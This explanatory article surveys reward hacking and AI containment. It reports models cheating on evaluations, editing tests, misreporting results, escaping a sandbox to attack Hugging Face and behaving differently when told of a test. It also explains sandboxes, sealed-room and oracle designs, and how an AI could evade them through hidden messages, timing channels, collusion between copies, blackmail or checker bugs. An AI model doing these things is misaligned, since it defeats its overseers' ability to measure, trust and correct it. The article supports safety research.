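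The most serious case was in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, first exchanging messages through it and later gaining administrator control. When the system crashed, OpenAI discovered the exploits, repaired the flaws and continued training. Rogero argues that training while the exploits were succeeding reinforced cooperation in finding them. The attack was a loophole if judged only by its effect on the scorer, because the models were trying to read the answers, not change the marking. Reward tampering is therefore not always the more harmful kind of reward hacking.

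A cheat can also spread between agents without any training. Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Fourteen percent of the agents eventually cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

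Loopholes in training can have sillier results. Rogero recounts that OpenAI once trained models with a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention these creatures, and did so more often after OpenAI used some of those answers to train new models.

### How often current models cheat

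Cheating has become common enough to spoil measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to work out the contents of a hidden set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

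| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because the cheating affected several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Excluding those attempts removes nearly all the test's evidence on such tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

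The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in all five models it checked for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). An automated monitor read the records of security tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The rates include failed attempts, and AISI knows of no cheating that has inflated its published results.

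A configuration mistake made one task impossible. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's testing system by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it might have worked against a less secure system.

Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, the reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

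AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter more. According to Rogero, two other comparisons found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one developer's models, and a third comparison found the opposite. There is more agreement that the cheats have become more sophisticated.

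The newest models from some developers score much better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

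These figures measure something slightly different from AISI's. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which was harmful but did not involve tampering with a scorer. An average can also hide a concentrated problem, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 percent.

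### Telling a model that it is being tested

A low rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models were known to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

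This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of tasks designed to tempt agents, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Some of these cases first looked like grader mistakes because the model's explanations sounded honest, but a closer reading showed that it had misreported numbers in its own code. It also exploited known flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice judged that the model lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, so much of its improvement may be limited to tasks that look like traps.

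OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) reached a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test, or an incorrect one, changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

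The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating announced a test and stated that it measured how agents behave. The model may have responded to that purpose rather than to being tested, which would reconcile the two findings. A model might cheat more on a safety test than in real use if it mistakes the test for one of skill, and less if it guesses the purpose correctly.

cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic looked for internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that they shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its automated audits, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The company did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

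METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since a developer that can detect and report cheating would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. A later model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR does not think ordinary testing before release can show whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehavior, and says that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

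## Sandboxing the system and protecting its scorer

Sandboxing means running a system where it can reach the outside world, its scorer and its own code only through channels its developers have defined. In a coding test, for example, the model may work inside a virtual computer that holds a copy of the project and has no internet connection, while the tests that decide its score run on another machine. Isolating the system from each of these three blocks a different kind of tampering.

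| Out of the system's reach | What this blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | Feedback tampering through outsiders, and looking up answers | Feedback tampering through the people who use or grade the system |
| The scorer's code and the stored rewards | Reward-function tampering | Input tampering, and loopholes in the scorer |
| The system's own parameters and training code | Direct self-modification | Behaviour that affects what training reinforces |

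The AI that approved its own plans on a city's website needed access to the website to do so. Cutting off the internet also stops models from copying published fixes, which NIST reported in cases such as o3 downloading newer code for "a lesson". An agent that can't write to its reward program can't install a forged reward function, and the chess agent could reset its own goal only through a bug in its text interface.

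Even when a system is sandboxed, the scorer has to receive its work, so at least one channel always stays open. The system can use that channel to mislead the scorer without changing the scorer's code.

### Writable, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how access to the tests affects cheating. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. For instance, if a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test might require 5. In another version, the tests required both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was faulty, so a model could pass only by cheating.

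The larger tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In the standard setup, where models could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks with one altered value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 on 49 percent.

When the researchers hid the tests, the rate of successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Honest programmers use tests too, to see exactly what the code should do. The low rate also counts only successful cheating. A model can't fit its code to a test it can't see, so the rate doesn't show whether the model would cheat if it had access to the tests.

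Read-only tests were a compromise. Models could still consult the tests, but the scoring program reversed any edits before running them, so editing the tests no longer worked. Performance on the original tasks recovered. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1. On the contradictory tasks, editing tests made up more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which read-only access does not stop.

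A model can cheat on tests without editing the test file. One way is special-casing, or hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. Another is to exploit the way the tests run. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created an object that the program would treat as equal to any string. The test file was unchanged, but its comparison no longer checked anything. Protecting the file was not enough, because the scorer ran the model's code alongside the tests. If the scorer ran that code separately and accepted only plain text and numbers back, this trick would fail, though special-casing would still work.

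Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible. They also tried leaving the tests writable and letting models stop and ask for human help. This reduced cheating on the contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, with a fairly small drop in performance, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Restricting access and letting models ask for help each worked best on different models, so developers have reason to combine them.

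### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes isolation much further. Its design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), seals an agent in a room and has it optimize reward only within its current episode, so that isolation removes the agent's incentive to influence the outside world as well as its opportunity to do so.

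BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. Each episode also has a time limit, and the next one begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

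Suppose an episode has ten steps and good answers earn 0.7 each. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step, it gives up the other six rewards, which total 4.2. The operator might then do something outside that greatly increases the agent's power, but this can't raise the rewards of an episode that has already ended.

In a causal influence diagram, paths run from the agent's actions through the operator to the outside world, and from there to rewards in later episodes. None leads back to a reward in the current episode, so the agent has no instrumental goal of influencing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *unambitious*.

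The argument depends on both the sealed room and the agent's short horizon. An agent that cared only about the current episode could still seek outside help before the episode ended if it had an internet connection. An agent in a sealed room that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to carry out a plan after the operator left the room.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and an outer concrete box with a metal shield against radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall. The operator can see its screen but can't reach the hardware, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues think a large company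 could afford this and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

### Learning the right explanation of reward

BoMAI has to learn from experience what its reward depends on, and it could reach the wrong conclusion. The computer has stored the episode's rewards by the time the door opens, but the stored numbers can still be changed. The agent might suppose that its reward is whatever number ends up in memory, not the number the operator entered. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both explanations fit all its experience, as both explanations of the number on the box did. An agent that accepted the wrong one might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later overwrites the memory.

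The causal influence diagram does not rule this out, because the agent plans using its own beliefs about the world rather than the designers' diagram. Cohen and colleagues therefore bias the agent towards the right explanation.

The agent considers many *world-models*, which are programs that take its actions as input and predict the operator's replies and the rewards. At the start of each episode, it picks the model that its experience makes most probable and plans with that one. While predicting events within an episode, a program can use only a limited working memory of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory. Before it has any experience, the agent gives each program a weight that falls as ℓ grows:

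weight ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

If β is 0.1 and two programs are otherwise alike, one that needs three more cells starts with a thousandth of the other's weight.

This favours programs that wait until an episode is over to compute what happened outside the room. Nothing outside can affect the room while the door is closed, so such a program can predict the episode from the room's contents alone. A program that makes the current reward depend on what the operator will do after leaving has to compute those later events before it can predict the reward, which should take more memory.

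This measure leaves out information that a program could store in its internal states, the settings that determine its next step. A later version of the proposal, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), therefore counts these states too, and treats a doubling of their number as one extra cell of memory.

### The theorem and its assumption

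Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the current episode bring about. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has four steps:

1. As the agent gains experience, its most probable model becomes as accurate as one likes about what happens when the agent follows its own policy. This requires the true model to be among those it considers.
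2. If β is small enough, the agent will very probably reach a point after which it never again picks a model that needs more memory within an episode than the true one.
3. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
4. From that point on, the model the agent picks is accurate and needs no more memory than the true one, so it must be benign.

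The third step, which Cohen and colleagues call the *space requirements assumption*, is the weakest part. It could fail, even though it seems reasonable that describing a room and the world around it takes more memory than describing the room alone. The agent compares whole programs, and one might predict the room with a clever shortcut and use the memory saved for a rough account of later events outside. If this program were accurate enough, the assumption would be false, and increasing the memory penalty would not help.

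The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks. A pendulum with 3 state variables needed a layer of 8 units, while a walking robot with 24 variables needed 400. A harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600, so network size depended on more than the number of variables. These networks also chose actions and did not have to predict the world. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption, and suggest checking whether a model needs more memory when its environment contains another environment.

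The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger before then is small. The agent never observes the outside world directly, so it should know that an open door ends its rewards long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside. People could teach it about the door early on. The argument is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before anyone rewards it.

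Finally, no computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times. Developers could copy the room and the short episodes, but the proof would not automatically apply to a neural network trained that way. Training may not produce a system that maximises reward within the episode, and nobody knows how to give a network exactly this preference between explanations.

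### What people could use the boxed agent for

BoMAI is in effect an oracle, since it acts only by printing text. Operators could ask it for a research plan or a solution to a problem and remember the answer when they leave. A human mentor explores on its behalf by choosing the actions in some episodes, and is more likely to do so when the agent expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of episodes shrinks towards zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because it would draw every possible conclusion from what it has seen.

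However, the reward depends on the operator's judgement, so the agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer even if it is wrong. The sealed room does not protect against this feedback tampering. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can improve the procedure by trial and error, because the agent has no wider plan to advance by deceiving them. If operators find that a solution was faulty, they can ask in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal, and so become better judges. This works for mistakes that people can discover and survive. A faulty design for a drug or a power station could still do great harm once people use it, even if the agent never intended any.

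The 2021 version includes two variants that aim at correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator picks the winner. The hope is that a false argument will be harder to defend against a capable opponent. In ordinary debates between AI systems, either side could gain by seizing control of the procedure. The room is meant to prevent this, and both agents lose if the door opens early.

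The other variant rewards the agent for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability c that an event will happen. The agent's score is log c if it happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. If the agent's explanations raise the operator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the score (using natural logarithms) rises by 0.47 if the event happens and falls by 0.92 if it does not. The agent predicts outcomes as if its actions could not affect them, so it has no reason to make a forecast come true. Cohen and colleagues note that without the room, the agent would have a reason to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

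They take blackmail more seriously than deception. The agent could demand high rewards by threatening harm outside the sandbox, and since it does not care what happens there, it would have no reason to call off the threat. But it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the sandbox. This is a good reply if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions would carry it out. Limiting the content of answers would leave less room for threats and persuasion.

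### Whether isolation will hold

The main objection to isolation is that it usually limits a system's opportunities to tamper without removing its incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues expected tampering to become more common as agents grew more capable. A sandbox does not get stronger as the system inside it becomes more capable, so the system can find and exploit more of its flaws.

BoMAI is a partial exception because its sealed room removes the agent's motive as well as its opportunity. The design's safety still depends on the room staying sealed. If the room leaks, help from outside could reach the agent before the episode ends, and both the motive and the opportunity return.

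Ordinary sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, although the attack looked like a search for answers. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models targeted government websites, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

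Defenders of isolation can reply that it need not hold forever to be useful. If several layers of defence each stop or detect some attempts, developers may learn that a system is trying to escape before it succeeds. Suppose a sandbox stops 99 percent of attempts and a separate monitor notices 60 percent of them, whether or not they succeed. If developers shut the system down at the first alarm, the probability that it ever gets out unnoticed is

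0.01 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. If they ignore the alarms and let it keep trying, it will almost certainly get out in the end. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how people respond to a warning.

A detection rate of 60 percent is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, the better of two language models used as monitors caught 57 to 65 percent of the cheating on the larger tasks. The monitors missed some cases because the cheating model gave a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions. On smaller, single-function problems, they caught 86 to 89 percent.

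The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently and that the system does not learn from failed attempts. But a flaw that lets a system out of its sandbox may also let it alter the records the monitor reads, and a capable system might make no attempt until it expects to succeed. An extra layer may detect little that the others miss. When Gabor and colleagues checked coding agents for cheating, a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

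OpenAI's technical report on the July attack concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be strong and independent of one another. The company had switched off some safeguards during the evaluation to measure what the models could really do. It says the system-level safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the attack.

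## Limiting the questions and the answers

Even a perfect sandbox has to let answers out, and a long answer can contain persuasion, threats or hidden instructions. *Query restriction* limits which questions a system may receive and which answers it may give. The main design of this kind is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017. The designers write a list of answers they consider safe, the oracle picks one, and its reward depends on the outcome.

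### A list of safe answers

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, compares the danger to the leak of a secret key. A user, Alice, reads the oracle's answers, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. If Eve learns the key, the oracle gets the maximum reward. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to release the oracle, and Eve stands for Alice after she has heard it. Alice doesn't know the key's length, so she has to estimate it and keep the oracle's answers well under that length.

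The length of a message is measured in bits, each a choice between two options. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32, so it could not convey a 6-bit key. A list also lets Alice inspect every possible answer in advance, whereas allowing any answer below a certain length would admit mostly meaningless strings.

Suppose the list L names companies and Alice wants to know which one's shares will do best this year. If |L| is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the one the oracle picked, the reward at the end of the year is

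R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

With five companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for picking the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. The choice of formula affects which company it picks. A steady company that is certain to come second gives a reward of 0.75, while a risky one that is equally likely to come first or last gives 0.5 on average, so the oracle picks the steady one. Armstrong also suggests R = 1/r, where r is the company's rank, for users who care mostly about finding the winner. The steady company then gives 0.5 and the risky one 0.6 on average, so the oracle picks the risky one.

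Alice doesn't have to tell the oracle her formula. A skilled oracle could predict how she will score each outcome, which lets her ask for things she can recognise but not define. It also means the oracle aims at whatever she will actually reward.

### Why the reward must be episodic

An *episodic reward* counts only until the current question is settled. If rewards from later questions also counted, the oracle could send three bits of a six-bit key today and the other three tomorrow, and no limit on single answers would stop it. An episodic reward removes this incentive, because sending half the key earns the oracle no reward on the current question.

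The condition might fail slightly, so that the oracle gives a little weight to future episodes. Armstrong's remedy is to make the oracle lose more reward when it gives a misleading answer. If the best answer earns 0.90 on average and the next best earns 0.89, the oracle loses only 0.01 by choosing the next best to send a signal, and even a small weight on future episodes could outweigh that loss. If the next best earns 0.40, the oracle loses 0.50. Alice should therefore prefer short lists of answers and questions with one clearly best answer that she can check later.

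Training a system with episodic rewards does not guarantee that it will care only about the current episode. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this in the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. He argued that we can't conclude a trained model won't manipulate just because manipulation earns no reward. Hacker-Opus, the model that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward, showed no sign of seeking it beyond the current episode, but this evidence comes from only one model.

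### Splitting a question between oracles

Suppose Alice's question has 1,024 possible answers, which take 10 bits to tell apart, and she thinks only 5 bits are safe. She could number the answers and ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the number and another for the last 5. Each oracle then has only 32 options. But Alice can't act on half a number, so she has to read both halves before rewarding either oracle. Between them, the oracles can send any message of up to 10 bits, and if it leads to their release, both get the maximum reward.

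Two oracles can pass on a dangerous message together without communicating with each other. If the second oracle would complete such a message whenever it could, the first has a reason to begin one. In Armstrong's example, there are a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. One oracle gives the first digit of the door's number and the other gives the second. Each has only ten possible answers, but can still pass on three bits, so together they can transmit a six-bit key.

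The remedy is to check and reward each part of the answer before asking for the next. In a safer version of the puzzle, there are ten doors, each leading to ten more, with a sign behind the correct first door. Alice asks which of the first ten doors to take and goes through it. She gives the reward and asks about the next ten only after she sees the sign. Similarly, if the 1,024 answers were the parts of a machine with 32 units of 32 parts each, a technician could confirm which unit was faulty before asking which part was.

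Alice still receives 10 bits in total. The procedure is safer because the first oracle gains nothing from events after its reward, so it has no reason to leave half a message for the second oracle to finish. The procedure only works for questions that can be broken into steps that can be checked separately.

Wiping the oracle's memory between questions is a weaker substitute. Sarma and Hay list resets and yes-or-no answers among the proposed controls. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) considers an oracle that has harmful goals and is under both restrictions. He concludes that it might in principle still smuggle out a dangerous message over many answers. Whether it could in practice is unclear, and depends partly on how well it could hide that some of its answers were dishonest.

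### Questions that survive being answered

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer and act on it, so the answer can change the outcome that determines the reward. Armstrong calls a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer when the oracle stays silent is also the best answer when the oracle gives it. In symbols, the same answer o must come out of both sides of

argmax E[R(o) | no answer] = argmax E[R(o) | the oracle answers o]

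where E is the expected value and argmax picks the answer on the list for which that value is highest.

The question of which of ten cities will have the most rain next month is suitable for an oracle, because a forecast does not affect the rain. The question of which of ten small companies will see its shares rise most may not be, because naming a company could lead people to buy its shares. In the extreme case, the prediction is self-fulfilling and the oracle's answer determines the outcome. The counterfactual oracle is meant to avoid this by earning reward only for answers that nobody reads.

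Armstrong tested a small neural network on a simple version of the problem. The network was given 14 of 26 companies, labelled A to Z, and had to pick the most profitable. Expected profits were 23 for A and fell by 1 with each letter. In one version, being picked added 10 to a company's profits if it was A, C, E and so on, and subtracted 10 if it was B, D, F and so on.

| Companies on the list | Expected profits with no answer | Expected profit of each if named | Top answer preserved? |
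|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 23 and 21 | 33 and 31 | Yes |
| B and C | 22 and 21 | 12 and 31 | No |

The answer changes the profits in both rows, but it changes which company the oracle should pick only in the second. The network found the most profitable company less often when profits reacted to its answers, because it had to learn a more complicated rule. In that case, training rewarded it for knowing which companies its own answers would help.

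Alice can't test a question this way before asking it, since she doesn't know the top answer. She has to judge the question by how people will use the reply. One of Armstrong's sample questions in *Contest* is which of a thousand companies will gain most in a week, and the programmer is to invest discreetly to limit the effect.

More open-ended questions need a comparison to score the answer. To find the most promising of a thousand research projects, Alice can fund the one the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its pick does better. Her judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, but she knows which project the oracle chose and may favour it.

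A contest entrant suggested a way round this. The oracle ranks a million experiments, and a program picks three at random. People carry these out, and independent experts rank them by how much they taught, without knowing the oracle's ranking. The oracle is rewarded only if the two rankings agree, and people then see the names of the ten experiments it ranked highest. Ten names from a million carry nearly 180 bits, so the protection comes from settling the reward before anyone reads the names, rather than from a short list of possible answers.

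### Answers that a program can check

Some questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* discusses releasing only provably correct answers to formally specified questions, so that the system can output only what the question determines, or nothing. This works well when there is one correct answer. If Alice asks for the prime factors of a number in ascending order, a program can check the result by multiplying them, and the oracle cannot choose between different correct answers.

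A theorem has many valid proofs. In the comments on *Contest*, Armstrong said he could easily hide messages in a correct proof by adding extra lemmas and steps.

A long proof can have a lot of room for a hidden message. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the proof as correct and reports that it has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as betting that most of it is unnecessary. If one line in a hundred left a free choice between two valid versions, the proof could carry 170,000 bits, enough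 for about 3,500 words of English. Nothing suggests that it hides a message, but checking that the proof is correct would not reveal one.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to remove this freedom. A filter checks each proof and tells people only whether the system found one. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, because the timing of a reply can also carry information. People then recover a proof by asking a series of questions, each to a new copy of the system.

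1. They ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until a copy succeeds.
2. They ask whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0. If not, it must begin with 1.
3. They fix the remaining digits one at a time in the same way.

The result is the first, in numerical order, of the shortest proofs the system could find, so no copy chooses the wording. A copy can't fake success, because the filter requires a valid proof. It could pretend to fail, but it would then lose its reward. The method takes about two questions per bit, though Christiano describes a more elaborate version that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

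Christiano later added that the scheme does not work. Copies that reason alike might follow a common plan without communicating, such as reporting failure unless the proof contains a certain message. Each copy would give up its own reward to help the others, but several commenters thought a copy that cared only about its own reward would refuse. The scheme already follows the rule for split questions, because people reward each copy before they question the next. That rule gives no protection if the copies are willing to give up reward for one another.

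A program that checks answers also scores them, so a bug in it becomes a loophole. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in proof checkers after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen an agent try unless someone asked it to. Remedies include using several independently written checkers and proving that a checker is correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's proof and that separately written checkers also accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass every other test.

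### What the list protects

A short list of answers leaves an oracle little room for persuasion, but a single choice from the list can still do harm. A commenter on *Contest* imagined an oracle recommending a course of action while a hostile AI is about to emerge. If one option would stop that AI and another would let it win and set the oracle's reward to the maximum, the oracle recommends the second. The result is reward-function tampering through an answer the designers approved. The list does not protect the reward function, which still depends on the sandbox and on episodes ending before such outside help can arrive.

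The data used to calculate the reward are just as vulnerable to tampering. If an oracle is rewarded for the reported profits of the company it picks, it can earn more by picking one that will falsify its accounts. If people judge the outcome, the oracle has a reason to pick whatever will please them, although it can't argue for its choice. Making the oracle pick from a list does limit self-modification, because it can't write new code for itself. That protection disappears if the list includes a program that people will install on the oracle.

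The main safety claim depends on people knowing which answers are safe, and how many. Armstrong notes that the dangerous amount of information could be tiny if the box is easy to hack, or huge if the oracle has to convince many sceptical people who each have a veto. There can also be more possible answers than people realise. An entry to the contest asked which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster, and with only 20 neighbourhoods there are over a million possible answers. An oracle that can choose when to reply within 1,024 seconds, about 17 minutes, can convey up to 10 more bits through timing alone. Even a short list can be unsafe if it contains two drugs and people can't tell that one is poisonous.

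### The cost in usefulness

Armstrong accepts that making the oracle safe restricts its users, who can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. A list also contains only answers somebody has already thought of, so the oracle can help people choose among existing ideas but not come up with new ones. It is most useful for decisions where the options are known and the consequences are hard to foresee. According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the winning low-bandwidth entries were about predicting crime and criticising plans.

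Current language models are far from meeting these conditions. A choice among 32 options is barely enough to specify one letter or punctuation mark, while a model may write thousands of words in reply to one request. Users ask follow-up questions before they have checked the previous answer. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, each building on the last, and earn reward only at the end, an arrangement that the rule for split questions forbids. The agent also runs the code it writes, so its output can affect the world without persuading anyone.

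Developers could apply the design to narrower jobs, such as picking which of ten proposed repairs engineers should test first. The engineers can check the repair and assign the reward before they ask again. But the engineers or another system must first write the ten repairs, and much of the value of current models comes from doing that work.

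## Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can also earn reward by making a forecast come true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the oracle enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the oracle then receives full reward for accuracy. The *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed together with the low-bandwidth oracle, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. It is called counterfactual because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, although people usually do.

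### When honest forecasts stop paying

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², where o is the forecast and F is the true value. Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10. A forecast of 7, the average, has an expected score of −9, while a forecast of 8 has an expected score of −(16 + 4)/2 = −10. The logarithmic score is also proper, and developers use it, with the sign reversed, to train language models to predict text.

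These rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the announcement, so the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

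A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it is correct once people have heard it, which here means f(p) = p. Three forecasts meet this condition, but none of them minimizes expected squared error, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
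| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome more predictable, and the bank will probably fail.

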